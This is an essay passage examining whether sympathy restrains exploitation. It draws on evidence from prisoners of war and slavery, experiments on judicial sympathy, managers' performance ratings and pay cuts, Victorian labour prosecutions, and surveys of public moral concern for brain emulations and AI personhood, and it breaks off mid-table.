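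Whether captors enslaved their prisoners came to depend on religion. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote in 1625 that Christians no longer enslaved the prisoners they took from one another, and that Muslims followed a similar rule among themselves. Christians and Muslims still enslaved each other. When Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain took the Muslim city of Málaga in 1487, they demanded a ransom and enslaved most of the inhabitants, who could not pay it.

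New England's colonists also treated some defeated peoples better than others. After Oliver Cromwell beat the Scots at Dunbar in 1650, his government shipped about 150 prisoners to New England, where colonists bought roughly six to eight years of their labour. After a war with the Wampanoag and their allies in 1675–76, the colonists sold many captives into slavery in the West Indies. Neither group could retaliate, so fear of revenge does not explain why the Scots got a fixed term. The colonists may have sympathised more with fellow Protestants, or they may have been following a rule about whom one could enslave. Such a rule, like conscience in Smith's account, could protect Scots even if the colonists did not like them.

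Reciprocity can protect prisoners when both sides hold them. During the Civil War, the Confederacy threatened to enslave captured black soldiers. Lincoln answered in July 1863 that for every Union soldier the Confederacy enslaved, he would put a captured Confederate soldier to hard labour. Caplan's claim is about the abjectly defeated, who cannot make such a threat.

The Second World War provides better tests. Germany used roughly 13 million foreign civilians, prisoners of war and camp inmates as workers, most of them against their will. It generally kept British and American prisoners alive, partly because Britain and America held Germans. The historian Christian Streit estimated that 3.3 million of 5.7 million captured Soviet soldiers died. About two million had died by early 1942, before the German leadership had seriously tried to put them to work. Caplan's claim holds only if a victor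 without sympathy looks for profit. But the Nazis let potential workers starve, because they despised them and wanted the food for Germans.

After Germany's total defeat in 1945, the Soviet Union, France and Britain all put very large numbers of German prisoners to work. The Allies had agreed at Yalta that German labour could serve as reparations. The French used some prisoners to clear mines. In October 1946 the Allies hanged Fritz Sauckel, who had run Germany's forced-labour programme, while they were still using the labour of German prisoners themselves. The treatment of German prisoners had worsened once Germany could no longer retaliate. The US army cut the food of Germans held in America in the spring of 1945, when Germany no longer held American prisoners. But Americans had also just learned what was in the concentration camps, so anger may have been as important.

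International law allowed captors to make ordinary soldiers work, but required them to send prisoners home as soon as possible after peace. The Allies had not signed a peace treaty with Germany after the Second World War, which gave them an excuse to keep German prisoners longer. In Britain, clergymen and newspapers compared the prisoners' condition to slavery, and at Christmas 1946 the government let prisoners visit British homes. The last of them left in 1948. Sympathy probably shortened their captivity but did not prevent it.

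Stalin faced no such public, but he had released most of his German prisoners by 1950, and the last went home by early 1956. He may have wanted to win over East Germans, or found the prisoners less useful than he had hoped. Caplan's prediction that abject defeat leads to slavery fails even for Stalin if slavery means lifelong ownership that passes to children. But the prediction held for millions of people if slavery includes any work that people cannot refuse or leave. Some of them were prisoners of democracies whose citizens felt some pity for them.

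### Pity with and without a movement

Sympathy for enslaved people was partly a result of the abolitionist movement as well as a cause of it. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the 1750s. He saw the captives every day and was deeply religious, but the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* says he had no scruples about the trade at the time. He came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it.

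The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that people had questioned slavery in many civilisations, but that there was no lasting and successful moral campaign against it before the British one. If pity were enough to produce such campaigns, we would expect several. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown attributes the timing of the British campaign largely to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which were not intended to help slaves.

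Slavery sometimes ended without the masters' pity, as when Haitians won their freedom by force. The British campaign against slavery and the slave trade is much harder to explain without moral concern for slaves. Fear of revolt gave Parliament a reason to free slaves in Jamaica, but no reason to spend money stopping slave ships bound for Brazil. Even in Britain, sympathy had an effect because Dissenters had organised, elections were close enough for their votes to matter, and the navy was the strongest in the world.

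## Sympathy in courts and workplaces

Sympathy should have a better chance of influencing judges and managers than of influencing Parliament, which ended colonial slavery by changing the law for everyone at once. Judges and managers usually decide about one person at a time, often with that person present. On Econlib, Caplan said sympathy changes verdicts and makes managers too squeamish to act on what they know. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson put more weight on efficiency in court and on the difficulty of measuring work.

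### How efficient rules could survive

Hanson's view of courts comes from the American legal scholar Richard Posner. In *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973), Posner argued that the common law, the rules judges build up by deciding cases, mostly looks as if judges had been trying to make society as rich as possible. One of his main examples was a test for negligence that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, after a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Under this test, an owner is negligent if he failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If keeping a man on board costs 50 and removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 10,000, the expected saving is 100, so an owner who leaves the barge unattended is negligent.

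Judges do not earn more by choosing efficient rules, so it is not obvious why they would. Paul Rubin and George Priest argued in separate 1977 articles that people go to court more often over rules that cost them a lot, and tend to settle disputes under efficient rules. Inefficient rules therefore face more challenges.

Suppose someone challenges a bad rule every year but a good one only every five years, and judges decide each challenge by tossing a coin. A bad rule will last two years on average and a good one ten, so the good rule will be in force five-sixths of the time. Sympathy could decide every case without changing this, as long as judges pitied each side about equally often. If they consistently pitied the side that gained from the bad rule, and chose that rule in four challenges out of five, the good rule would be in force only about 56 per cent of the time.

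The argument works best when both sides expect more disputes of the same kind, as Rubin recognised. A railway that expects to face hundreds of farmers will pay for good lawyers to win a useful precedent and quietly settle the cases it might lose, while a farmer whose barn has burned down mostly wants compensation. The rules may then come to suit railways whether or not they are efficient. William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1979 that frequent challenges may also strengthen a bad rule instead of removing it, if judges usually follow earlier decisions.

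At least one area of law also shows little sign of steady improvement. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010), Anthony Niblett, Richard Posner and Andrei Shleifer followed a rule that limits lawsuits over purely financial losses through more than 450 American construction cases between 1970 and 2005. Courts in different states treated the rule differently, and the law did not settle on any version of it.

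People who cannot sue put no pressure on courts to change a bad rule. In *The Bondsman's Burden* (1998), the economist Jenny Wahl argued that Southern courts developed rules about slaves that were fairly efficient, but only for the owners, hirers and buyers who brought the cases. For instance, a man who hired a slave and carelessly let him drown had to compensate the owner.

Courts gave much less weight to the slave's own injury. In 1829 North Carolina's supreme court heard the appeal of John Mann, who had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia and shot her when she ran from a whipping. A jury had convicted him of assault. Judge Thomas Ruffin overturned the conviction because he thought slavery required the master's power to be absolute. He wrote of a severe struggle between "the feelings of the man, and the duty of the magistrate", but he owned slaves and had invested in trading them, so he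 may have exaggerated it. If he did feel pity, it didn't change his decision or the legal rule he set.

### The Croat and the Serb

Ruffin wrote about his feelings, but Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested whether sympathy affects judges who do not mention it. They gave 32 US federal judges up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was what counts as aiding and abetting such crimes. For half of the judges, the defendant was a regretful, conciliatory Croat, and for the other half he was a hateful Serb nationalist. His character could properly affect his sentence, but not the decision on whether he had committed the crime. They also varied a precedent in the file, which either supported the conviction or weakly supported overturning it.

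The earlier decision had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 per cent between the two men. Law professors who predicted the results had expected the earlier decision to matter more than the defendant. If sixteen judges heard each man's case, a gap of 45 percentage points would be about seven judges, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Judges may also have suspected that a man full of hatred was more likely to have meant to help the killers, although the legal facts were the same.

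The judges discussed precedent and policy in their written reasons and did not mention the defendant's character. That weakens some of the evidence for the efficiency hypothesis too. Richard Posner had supported his theory of negligence by reading about 1,500 published appeal decisions, but published reasons may be a poor guide to why judges ruled as they did.

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries. Outside the United States, they added a much stronger precedent, a disguised version of the tribunal's actual decision on the same facts. Sympathy again influenced the judges, and its estimated effect was larger than that of precedent, which the researchers could barely detect. This is also a problem for Rubin and Priest, because a good rule cannot outlast a bad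 one unless judges follow it between challenges. But the researchers chose a question on which the tribunal had contradicted itself, and they accept that the law clearly decides many other cases.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested whether sympathy affected rulings in a more ordinary dispute. In their preregistered experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They found no evidence that the more sympathetic party did better, and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. In the summary of an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) also reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a limit. Those judges may have sympathized with anyone hurt in an accident. The experiment would not have detected this, because such sympathy would raise the award in every version of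 the case.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 of the American judges with 91 students from elite law schools who decided the same war crimes appeal. The students followed the precedent rather than their sympathies, so legal training alone does not explain why judges would favour a likeable defendant over the law. Perhaps students still treat a legal problem as an exam, while judges are used to thinking about what will happen to the defendant.

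Eric Posner and Saran reran the experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that presumably feels nothing. Their paper, *Judge AI* (2025), reports that precedent strongly affected the model's decisions while sympathy did not. The case file alone therefore did not determine how the judges decided. However, the law students, who presumably had feelings, decided much as the model did.

### Six cases with two versions each

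The largest set of experiments is in *Heart Versus Head*, by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015). Between 2008 and 2013, they gave short written cases to about 1,800 judges, nearly all from the United States, at training sessions. Each judge saw one version of a case and answered anonymously.

| What judges had to decide | Less appealing litigant | More appealing litigant |
|---|---|---|
| Is pasting a false visa into a real passport forgery of an identity card? | Hired killer: 60% said yes | Father of a dying child: 44% said yes |
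| Does a doctor's statement obtained after the arrest excuse possession of marijuana? | Man of 19 with mild seizures: 54% said yes | Man of 55 dying of cancer: 84% said yes |
| May a prisoner overturn a jail's policy of strip-searching everyone? | Armed robber: 50% said yes | Student protester: 84% said yes |
| Should bankruptcy cancel a credit card debt? | Holidaymaker: 32% said yes | Carer for a sick mother: 52% said yes |
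| May prosecutors use drugs found after a doubtful drug test? | Worker with heroin: 55% said yes | Worker with marijuana: 44% said yes |
| How much extra should a polluter pay as punishment? | From another state: median $1.5 million | From the same state: median $1 million |

Pity may not explain all of these differences. A judge who wanted only to reduce crime would also prefer to keep the killer locked up for longer, and to convict a man who seemed to be selling heroin to schoolchildren. Judges may have thought the woman who borrowed to care for her mother was more likely to have meant to repay. These judges would be bending the law towards a result they considered better, which is closer to Richard Posner's theory than to Caplan's. The man dying of cancer is harder to explain this way, because the timing of a doctor's statement has little to do with crime or money.

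Judges could have selfish reasons to favour people from their own state. Wistrich and colleagues quote a former chief justice of West Virginia, who said that giving away out-of-state companies' money helped him to sleep and to win re-election. Alexander Tabarrok and Eric Helland found in *Court Politics* (1999) that awards against out-of-state businesses were larger where judges ran in partisan elections. The judges in the experiment could not win votes by answering an anonymous questionnaire, so they probably had some real preference for their own side, or had acquired a habit of favouring it.

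Experience did not reliably protect judges from these influences. The bankruptcy judges had handled hundreds of debts like the one in their case, and still treated the carer better. But 36 Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two marijuana users almost identically. The researchers also tested an early version of the strip-search case on 60 appeal judges in Ohio, using a robber and a nun arrested at an antiwar protest. The nun did slightly worse, though the difference could easily have been chance. That result, reported only in a footnote, suggests that the larger effects may not be typical.

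The cases also gave sympathy an unusually good chance of affecting the rulings. The legal questions were close, the litigants were extreme opposites, and the judges could not compromise, for example by convicting the dying man and suspending his sentence. Even so, most judges would apparently have given the killer and the father the same ruling. In *Why Choose?*, Maroney accepts that liking or disliking a litigant can sway a ruling, but argues that we can learn little from the experiments about judges' emotions more broadly.

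### From a sympathetic case to a rule

The strip-search experiment offers some direct evidence on whether judges' sympathy for a litigant carries over into the rules they make. Some judges read that the prisoner was suing alone, and others that the suit was on behalf of everyone in the same position. When the student sued alone, 84 per cent of judges ruled for her, but only 65 per cent did when she represented a group. About half ruled for the robber either way. The gap between the two prisoners was 34 points in the individual suits and 14 in the group suits, although the evidence that suing for a group narrowed it is only marginal. Wistrich and colleagues suspect that the group suit reminded judges of other prisoners, who resembled the robber more than the student.

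Strictly speaking, the reminder should have been unnecessary, because the student was asking the court to strike down the policy for everyone, even when she sued alone. Judges who forgot this would have changed how armed robbers are treated because they felt sorry for a student. Sympathy can shape the law this way when the first person to bring a case on a question happens to be appealing.

William Brennan, a justice of the US Supreme Court, credited his opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) to empathy for poor people who might wrongly lose their welfare payments. The court required a hearing before officials could stop the payments, and the decision influenced the law for decades. The rule also has an efficiency defence, since wrongly cutting off a family's only income can do far more harm than a few more weeks of payments. Brennan's sympathy may have drawn his attention to a harm that a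 less sympathetic judge would have overlooked.

Adam Glynn and Maya Sen found in *Identifying Judicial Empathy* (2015) that American appeal judges with daughters voted in favour of women's rights more often than judges with sons. Appeal courts set precedents, so a daughter's influence could reach people the judge never met. The cause might be knowledge rather than sympathy, since a father may learn more about discrimination from his daughter.

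Instructions on how to interpret a law can limit sympathy's influence. *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, by Katz, reports two experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. Sympathy swayed participants less when Katz told them to follow the law's plain meaning than when he told them to follow the legislature's intent, presumably because plain meaning leaves less room to justify the result they prefer.

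As a rough guess, sympathy changes who wins in 2 per cent of cases. Benjamin Cardozo, who later joined the Supreme Court, thought in 1924 that the law settled at least nine-tenths of cases in advance. If the other tenth are open, and a contrast as stark as those in *Heart Versus Head* changes about a fifth of the decisions in them, sympathy would change the winner in 2 per cent of all cases. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found a somewhat higher rate for juries in *The American Jury* (1966), for which judges described how they would have decided more than 3,500 criminal trials. Judge and jury disagreed in about a quarter of the trials, and the jury's sympathies explained roughly a fifth of the disagreements, or about 5 per cent of all trials.

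Both figures are consistent with Hanson's description of sympathy in the courts as a "real but minor influence". But they come from comparisons of litigants who all had the right to a hearing, so they do not measure how the law would treat people whom no judge, juror or voter cared about. Lydia's case is better evidence on that.

### Ratings that managers do not believe

Caplan's claim about squeamish managers is easiest to test where managers admit privately that a worker is bad but do not say so officially. American schools provide some of the clearest evidence. *The Widget Effect* (2009), a report by the non-profit New Teacher Project, found that in districts with only two ratings, more than 99 per cent of teachers were rated "satisfactory". Yet 81 per cent of administrators said their school had a tenured teacher who was performing poorly.

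Many states then reformed their rating systems. Matthew Kraft and Allison Gilmour studied 24 of them in *Revisiting The Widget Effect* (2017) and found that in most, less than 1 per cent of teachers got the lowest rating. School leaders in one city district thought that more than three times as many teachers were below standard as they had rated that way, so they had withheld low ratings from many teachers they thought deserved them.

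Some principals told Kraft and Gilmour that they avoided giving bad ratings because the conversations were uncomfortable. But they also said that a bad rating took a lot of time to document, that it might discourage a teacher who could improve, that dismissal was difficult, and that the replacement might be worse. A principal with no sympathy could have given most of these reasons. It is also easy for principals to be lenient, because they do not lose their own money when children learn less.

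Private firms show a similar pattern. The economists James Medoff and Katharine Abraham studied the records of one large American company, where about 95 per cent of managers and professionals received one of the top two ratings out of four. *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (I. M. Jawahar and Charles Williams, 1997) combined 22 studies and found that managers gave higher ratings when pay or promotion depended on them than when they were for research or training. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average worker ahead of about 63 per cent of colleagues. Managers who could not tell good work from bad would have had no reason to give higher ratings when pay or promotion was at stake, so Hanson's measurement problem cannot be the whole explanation.

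*Behind the Mask* (1987) reports what 60 executives told Clinton Longenecker, Henry Sims and Dennis Gioia about why they distorted employees' ratings. Some had protected a good worker who was going through a divorce or an illness, which sounds like sympathy. Others wanted to get their staff larger raises, avoid a quarrel, or hide their department's problems from their own superiors. One common trick was to rate a difficult employee highly so that another department would take him. Fear of lawsuits can push ratings up or down, since a bad rating may provoke a discrimination claim, but a record of good ratings makes a later dismissal hard to defend.

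An experiment gives some idea of how much output employers lose when supervisors are lenient. In *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (2013), Johannes Berger, Christine Harbring and Dirk Sliwka let some supervisors rate workers freely and made others give a fixed share of low grades. The ratings determined the workers' bonuses. Workers under the stricter system produced about 6 to 12 per cent more, but when workers could sabotage each other, strict grading reduced output. Caplan could say that kindness leads ordinary supervisors to waste up to a tenth of their workers' potential, and Hanson could answer that most real jobs need colleagues to help each other.

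Some large firms graded employees strictly for years. Microsoft, for example, made managers rank employees against each other until 2013, when it dropped the system after complaints that it damaged teamwork. If sympathy were the main obstacle to harsh evaluation, Microsoft would have had little reason to stop, since it had already overcome that obstacle.

### Bad news

Most people dislike telling someone bad news even if they did not cause it. In 1970, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser asked participants to pass on a telephone message and found them much more willing to reveal what it was about when the news was good. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson later tested whether this reluctance comes from private discomfort by having participants tell someone that he had failed an intelligence test. If he could see them, they took about twice as long to begin as participants with good news, but they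 did not delay if he could not.

This result suggests that people hesitate partly because they want to look sympathetic. A manager with this motive can avoid firing a worker in person by sending an email or hiring a consultant to do it. Otherwise, it may not matter to the worker whether his manager feels bad about firing him or only wants to look sympathetic.

In *License to Layoff?* (2024), Daniel Keum and Stephan Meier tested whether managers care what happens to workers after laying them off. They found that American firms laid off more people after states made unemployment benefits more generous. We would expect this if managers had been holding back to spare workers hardship, but there are also selfish explanations. Remaining workers may resent a layoff less if their former colleagues are getting by, and people may accept lower pay for a job they might lose if the benefits are better.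 Still, this is one of the few studies in which managers responded to a change that affected workers' suffering more than the cost of dismissing them.

### Why firms avoid pay cuts

The economist Truman Bewley asked employers about another kind of harshness, cutting pay. During the recession of the early 1990s, he interviewed more than 300 business people, union leaders and advisers to the unemployed in the north-eastern United States. With so many people looking for work, firms could presumably have cut pay and still found workers, but few did. Bewley reported the reasons in *Why Wages Don't Fall During a Recession* (1999).

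Managers told him that a pay cut would damage morale. More than deliberate slacking, they expected that insulted workers would stop caring about the firm's aims, complain to each other and leave once the economy recovered. Workers would accept a cut if it clearly saved many jobs. Carl Campbell and Kunal Kamlani also surveyed 184 firms, and found in 1997 that employers were especially worried about losing their best people, who could most easily find other jobs.

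The same firms did lay people off, which counts against sympathy as the main reason. Suppose a workshop with ten employees, each paid 100, has to save 100. It can cut everyone's pay by a tenth or dismiss one person. An employer who cared only about his workers' welfare would probably cut pay, since ten people each losing a tenth of their income suffer less harm in total than one person losing all of it. The managers Bewley interviewed usually preferred the dismissal. They explained that a laid-off worker takes his unhappiness with him, whereas ten workers with reduced pay are unhappy at work every day.

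People may describe kind behaviour as good business because they are embarrassed to sound soft, so what managers tell an economist can't establish whether they act from sympathy or for profit. Experiments do support managers' fears about pay cuts. For *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2013), Sebastian Kube, Michel André Maréchal and Clemens Puppe hired people to catalogue books in a German library, using an advertisement that suggested pay of €15 an hour. Those who learned on arrival that they would get €10 catalogued about a fifth fewer books than those who got €15, and those who got €20 did not catalogue significantly more.

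The cut still looks profitable for the employer in that job. Pay fell by a third and output by a fifth, so the employer paid less per book. The employer would lose by the cut only if the workers also became careless, left early or told others not to apply. Bewley's managers worried about these problems in long-term jobs.

### Do workers repay kindness?

If workers reward generous employers with extra effort, even an employer who feels no sympathy for them has a reason to be generous. In 1982, George Akerlof called this trade of good pay for good work a "partial gift exchange".

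Stefano DellaVigna, John List, Ulrike Malmendier and Gautam Rao measured workers' sympathy for their employers in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (2022). They hired temporary workers to prepare mailings for charities, and varied the pay for each envelope, what each envelope was worth to the employer, and whether the worker received an unexpected gift. People worked even when extra envelopes earned them nothing. If they had cared how much the employer gained, they should have worked harder when each envelope was worth more to it, but they did not. They seemed instead to get some satisfaction from doing a decent job.

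The gifts did not make people work faster, but they did make them more willing to stay and do extra work. A self-interested employer might therefore give gifts before asking for overtime, but not otherwise. These jobs were short, however, and people may become more loyal over years. Together with the library experiment, the results suggest that self-interested employers have more reason to avoid insulting their workers than to be generous to them. This fits the earlier experiments on control, in which distrust reduced effort.

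Some managers are generous anyway. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022), Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire studied firms that replaced a chief executive who had no business degree with one who did. Within five years, wages fell by about 6 per cent in the United States and 3 per cent in Denmark compared with similar firms, but sales and investment did not grow faster. The earlier managers had apparently been paying workers more than the firm needed to.

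This is close to the evidence Caplan needs, since someone was giving up profit and workers were gaining. But sympathy may not explain all of the difference. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) that once state laws protected managers from hostile takeovers, they paid workers more, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. A manager who only wanted to avoid trouble would behave the same way. The 3 to 6 per cent is therefore probably an upper limit on what a sympathetic executive adds to pay compared with an executive from business school, and it leaves out any sympathy the two share.

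### Prison for leaving a job

Until 1875, British employers could use the Master and Servant laws to have a worker prosecuted and jailed with hard labour for leaving before his contract ended. An employer who broke the same contract faced only a civil claim. In *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013), Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman studied how employers used this power. Between 1858 and 1875 there were about 10,000 prosecutions a year in England and Wales.

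Naidu and Yuchtman compared counties that specialised in textiles, iron or coal. When the price of a county's main product rose, labour there became scarcer, workers had better offers elsewhere, and employers prosecuted more of them. If sympathy had determined whether employers prosecuted, prosecutions should not have risen with these prices. The pattern fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coerced labour, since the law made it hard for workers to take those better offers.

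Workers may have got steadier wages in return. Naidu and Yuchtman argue that because the law held workers to their contracts in good years, employers could afford to pay them more steadily in bad ones. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in the counties that had had the most prosecutions, and varied more with demand. A worker might reasonably have preferred a steady wage, but he would not have needed the threat of prison to keep to a contract that still suited him.

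These employers lived in a country that had freed the slaves in its colonies a generation earlier, and Manchester's manufacturers had signed petitions against the slave trade. Many of them must have known the men they prosecuted, or at least the foremen who knew those men. We do not know how many other employers could have gone to court and chose not to. The law ended after trade unions campaigned against it and the reform of 1867 gave many urban workmen the vote, so the workers' power probably mattered more than their employers' feelings.

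The contrast with modern executives may arise because many Victorian mill owners and ironmasters owned their firms, and so paid for any mercy themselves. An executive who overpays his staff by 5 per cent is mostly spending the shareholders' money.

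## Whether people would sympathise with emulations

Victorian mill owners knew that the workers they prosecuted were human, but someone who employed an emulation might doubt that it was, and Caplan thinks almost everyone would. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson took Caplan to expect people to sympathise with emulations about as much as with mammals. Caplan replied on Econlib that people would treat emulations worse than that, "closer to the way we treat videogame characters". He pointed to episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes change at once when they learn that someone who looks human is a machine inside. He also wrote on Bet On It that people feel only mild empathy for other animals, and that legal systems would not count emulations as human if most people didn't.

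Hanson expects people to respond to how an emulation behaves. In a passage that Caplan quoted on Econlib, he argued that emulations would be more articulate and expressive than most humans, and could quickly convince people that they act like creatures with pain, desires and personalities. He said viewers already feel this way about the robots in *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica*, and think nobody should hurt them.

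"Mammals" is a loose standard, because people treat some mammals much better than others. A family may spend thousands of dollars on surgery for its dog and still eat pork.

### Thirteen characters and two dimensions

The two economists argued over a study of mind perception, or how far people credit a being with experience (feeling pain or joy) and agency (planning and acting). Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked website visitors to compare thirteen characters. Seven were living humans, including a fetus, a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the visitor. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet.

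Each survey asked one question about all 78 possible pairs of characters, such as which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. Eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities, and six were about personal judgements, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. Visitors completed 2,399 surveys, about a hundred for each question.

The researchers then used factor analysis to find capacities that rise and fall together across characters. If the characters that score high on fear also score high on pain and hunger, the three are treated as signs of one underlying dimension. Eleven capacities, led by hunger, fear and pain, formed a dimension they called Experience, which accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. Seven others, including self-control, memory and planning, formed a second, Agency, which accounted for 8 per cent.

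Reluctance to harm a character correlated strongly with its Experience score (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with its Agency score (0.26). Judgments of how much a character would deserve punishment for causing a death showed the reverse pattern. If people judged emulations this way, they might hold a brilliant one responsible for its mistakes and still not mind hurting it.

Kismet scored close to zero on Experience but much higher on Agency, where *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) places it between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl.

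### What the robot's score means

Caplan was "completely flabbergasted" that Hanson found this study encouraging. He pointed out on Econlib (2017) that people rated a dead body higher on Experience than a working robot, while every living character made of biochemicals scored at or above the midpoint. He concluded that most people apparently do not think the robot is conscious at all.

Hanson replied that Kismet scored low because people did not think it could feel pain, pleasure or rage, and that an emulation would give them much better reasons to believe it could. The description that people read supports him. Gray and colleagues described Kismet as responding to people with its gaze, facial expressions, posture and "vocal babbles", whereas an emulation could explain in clear English what hurts. The descriptions also varied in warmth, since Charlie, the dog, was described as "a beloved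 member of the Graham family" and Kismet as an example of a new class of robots.

The scores were also relative. Visitors said which of two characters had more of a given quality, and the researchers adjusted the scores to run between 0 and 1. A character that lost nearly every comparison would end up near zero even if people thought it felt a little. Experience is also not the same as consciousness, which was almost as closely related to Agency (0.69) as to Experience (0.71). Caplan therefore read too much into the zero, though it is still hard to see the study as evidence that people would sympathise with robots.

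Hanson also argued, in Overcoming Bias' *Philosophy Vs. Duck Tests*, that if it mattered to people in itself whether something was made of silicon or flesh, a larger survey should reveal this as a separate factor. He offered to bet that it would not, but Caplan considered factor analysis irrelevant to how people would treat emulations. Caplan had a point, because people might give any machine low scores for pain, fear and joy simply because it is a machine. Those scores would still rise and fall together, so the prejudice would appear as part of the Experience dimension and not as a separate factor. Hanson acknowledged that the material might have this kind of indirect effect, which his bet could not detect.

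The two dimensions may also depend on the method. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) used a different method and found three groups of capacities, which they called body, heart and mind. The body group includes hunger and pain, and the heart group includes pride and embarrassment. People may therefore refuse to believe that software gets hungry but still accept that an emulation can be humiliated.

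### The bets they could not agree on

Hanson offered Caplan a $10,000 bet at even odds that people in a survey would want to avoid hurting characters like those in *Westworld*. Caplan declined and gave three reasons on Econlib. First, he put little trust in research on weird topics, because such topics attract unusual researchers. Second, he found Hanson's reading of the study so unconvincing that he saw little connection between the bet and their disagreement. Third, he said that even if people called emulations "as human as you or me" in a survey, their answers would predict little about their behaviour, since most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat.

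The first reason is weak. A commenter called Tiago replied that if the original study was biased, a careful larger one would show it, so Caplan should have been glad to bet. The third reason is much more serious, because anyone can express sympathy in a questionnaire without giving anything up.

Caplan offered to bet Hanson that no country with more than ten million people would give any AI the right to quit its job unilaterally, and that the United States would not extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude, to AIs. He was happy to bet over a century, but because both men would probably be dead by then, he suggested that Hanson pay him immediately. Caplan would then pay Hanson back at generous odds if either event happened while both were alive.

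Caplan would probably win these bets even if he were wrong about sympathy, because emulations may not exist in either man's lifetime. His later offer to bet $500 tested sympathy more directly. He predicted on Econlib that an emulation added to the original survey would score below 0.6 on Experience, but noted that a human fetus or a man in a vegetative state scored about 0.5. So Caplan would have won even if people had rated an emulation slightly above a fetus, though hardly anybody treats a fetus like a character in a video game.

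### The law on AI personhood

Caplan's legal predictions have held so far. No large country has made an AI system a legal person. Saudi Arabia came closest in 2017, when it announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a human face. The announcement was mainly publicity, and Sophia gained no known right to stop working for the company that built it.

Legislators who have considered legal personhood for AI have mostly moved against it. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", so that they could be liable for damage. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea, and by 2020 Parliament opposed it too. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny personhood to AI, and an Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would do the same and also ban marriage to an AI system.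 Courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that an AI system cannot be named as the inventor on a patent.

In 2011 the campaign group PETA sued SeaWorld under the Thirteenth Amendment, alleging that it kept five killer whales in slavery. The amendment bans slavery without saying who can be a slave, so PETA argued that it could cover whales. In 2012 a federal judge in California dismissed the case because he thought the amendment protected only persons. An emulation's lawyer would face the same objection but, unlike the whales' lawyers, could call the client to testify.

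Legal personhood is a poor measure of sympathy. Companies are legal persons, but few people sympathise with them, and the law punishes people who torture dogs even though dogs are property. Emulations could therefore get some protection from cruelty without any right to quit, much as some slave states allowed slavery but punished owners who killed their slaves.

### Surveys that describe a copied brain

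Some later surveys covered something much closer to an emulation than Kismet, which was a robot. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) report how 1,232 American adults rated their moral concern for eleven types of AI in late 2021, on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains had the highest average, 3.33, and characters in video games had the lowest, 2.46. According to Ladak and colleagues, human-like robots were also near the top, followed by digital copies of animal brains and animal-like robots.

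Contrary to Caplan's expectation, participants therefore did not put emulations close to video game characters. But 3.33 is only a little above the middle of the scale, and participants also expressed some concern for the game characters. Someone who says a game character deserves moderate concern may be answering generously because they don't have to give anything up.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that concern for brain copies had risen to 3.43 by the 2023 survey. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that concern for AIs generally also rose significantly between those years. All of these surveys come from the Sentience Institute, which hopes that people will extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. Caplan worried about this kind of self-selection, but the researchers had published their predictions in advance,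 and the public was more concerned about AIs than they had predicted.

The same people were less willing to grant AIs freedom. In 2021 about 82 per cent of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who would deliberately cause them pain, but 80 per cent also thought that AIs should be subservient to humans, so most must have agreed with both. While 59 per cent supported welfare standards for sentient AIs, only 37 per cent supported legal rights. Anthis and colleagues found that in 2023, 48 per cent wanted to ban making sentient AIs work without their consent. These questions presupposed that the AIs were sentient, which Caplan thinks people would deny.

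AIMS compares copied brains with other AIs, but Caplan's prediction compared them with mammals. An online experiment with about 400 Americans compared them with chimpanzees. Participants read about future "digital humans" whose simulated brains and bodies worked exactly like biological ones, and who could therefore suffer exactly as much. They rated the digital humans and chimpanzees from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the same as an ordinary human. Each participant then had a short conversation with GPT-4o, which argued that harming either a chimpanzee or a digital human was as bad as harming a biological human.

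| Average rating | Chimpanzee, before | Chimpanzee, after | Digital human, before | Digital human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 57 | 65 | 77 | 80 |
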